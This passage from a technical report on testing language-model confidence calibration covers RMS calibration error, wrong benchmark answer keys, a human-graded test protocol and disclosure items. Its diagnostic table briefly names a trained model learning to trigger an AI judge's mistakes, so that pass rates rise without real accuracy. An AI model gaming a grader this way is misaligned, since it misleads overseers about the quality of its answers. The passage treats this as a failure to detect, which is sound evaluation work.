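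Phan and colleagues report accuracy and *RMS calibration error*, which squares the gap in each group before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. On the five answers at the start of this report, it is 0.19 and ECE is 0.18. In early 2025, every model they tested had an RMS calibration error above 70%. GPT-4o was right on 2.7% of the questions and had a calibration error of 89%.

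The judge's prompt tells it to record 100% confidence when a response gives none, which can greatly increase the measured calibration error. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and gives 5% as its confidence, but leaves the number out of one answer in ten. Its RMS calibration error would be about 30%, all of it from the missing numbers.

A low calibration error isn't enough either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero.

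The larger concern is errors in the answer key. Phan and colleagues audited samples of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public set. For a biology, chemistry and health subset, the estimate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with experts and models, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

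Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models failed, which probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly will seem to fail if the key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the rest. The filter keeps 194 sound questions and, if no model repeats the key's mistakes, all 30 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 13%.

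Wrong answer keys make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, the opposite of the effect of a shared lenient judge. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence will be marked correct only 68% of the time if 15% of the keys are wrong and it never makes the same mistakes. Training it to report 68% confidence would make it underconfident.

### A test protocol

A test that avoids these problems needs human grades, but only for a sample:

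1. Freeze the finished model and collect its answers and stated confidences on new questions.
2. Have people grade a few hundred of these answers as they would a gold set, with the stated confidence hidden too, both for truth and for a match with the reference.
3. Remove the confidence from the same answers and have two judges grade them, the training judge and one from another developer.
4. Calculate each judge's false pass and false fail rates on these answers, and compare the training judge's rates with those from before training.
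5. Compare stated confidence, pass rates and human grades, both overall and by length, style, subject and difficulty.

The test grade has to measure what the confidence was trained to predict. Agnimo and colleagues scored long answers with a formula that rewards an answer for having more supported claims, up to 32. An answer with ten supported claims and no false ones gets 0.476 from that formula, but 1 if the grade is the share of claims that are true. A model trained to predict that share would look badly overconfident if it were tested with the formula.

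The number of human grades the test needs depends on the size of the error to be detected. A 7.5-point gap near 50% confidence is twice its standard error with about 180 graded answers, while a 2.5-point gap near 90% needs about 580. ECE can be misleading on samples of this size because it counts chance gaps as error. With 400 answers in ten groups of 40, a perfectly calibrated model that is right about half the time would typically have an ECE of about 0.06. It is safer to use three or four groups and report whether each gap is positive or negative.

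Having people grade only the answers the judge is unsure about may not save much work. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for legal exams, cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human grading. This method also misses answers that the judge wrongly passes with full confidence.

With both kinds of grade, a tester can split the model's error into two parts. For a group of answers with stated confidence c, training judge's pass rate r and human-graded accuracy p:

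c − p = (c − r) + (r − p)

Suppose the model states 80% confidence, the judge passes 57.5% of its answers and people pass 50%. Of the 30 points of overconfidence, 22.5 remain because training didn't bring the model's confidence down to the judge's pass rate, and 7.5 come from the judge passing more answers than people do. More training could remove the 22.5 points, but only better labels or an adjustment fitted to human grades could remove the other 7.5.

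Answer length needs a separate check because a confidence score that only tracks length can still do well on the test. In one of Agnimo and colleagues' datasets, where people had marked the errors, 27% of Llama 2 13B's shortest answers contained an error, compared with 85% of its longest. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the estimators, but within groups of similar length, length was close to chance. The trained model's confidence should do better than length on the whole test and still separate right answers from wrong ones within each length group.

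| Sign in the test | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Confidence matches the training judge's pass rate but not the human grades | The model learned the judge's errors |
| Confidence matches neither | Training stopped too soon, or the loss was not a proper scoring rule |
| The gap appears mainly in long or polished answers | The judge's errors depend on style |
| The false pass rate is higher than before training, and the pass rate rose without human-graded accuracy | The model learned to trigger the judge's mistakes |
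| Both judges agree with each other but not with people | The judges share mistakes |
| Judges and people agree on matches with the reference, but many matching answers are false | The reference answers are wrong |
| AUROC falls to about 0.5 within length groups | The confidence mostly tracks length |

### What a report should disclose

*SoK* recommends that every grade carry a record of the rubric, the judge's version, the prompts and the checks, and that graders repeat the human comparison whenever the judge model changes. For a model trained on judge labels, a report should also give:

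- the judges used for training and for testing, and what each one saw, such as a reference answer or search results;
- what a label of 0.7 means, whether a chance of being entirely right, a share of true claims or a rubric score;
- how many refusals, unreadable verdicts and missing confidences there were, and how the researchers counted them;
- the training judge's false pass and false fail rates before and after training, with the number of human grades behind each;
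- accuracy, Brier score, ECE and AUROC by human grades, with margins of error, next to the same figures by each judge;
- results by answer length, and the AUROC of length alone;
- how many reference answers people checked, and how many were wrong.
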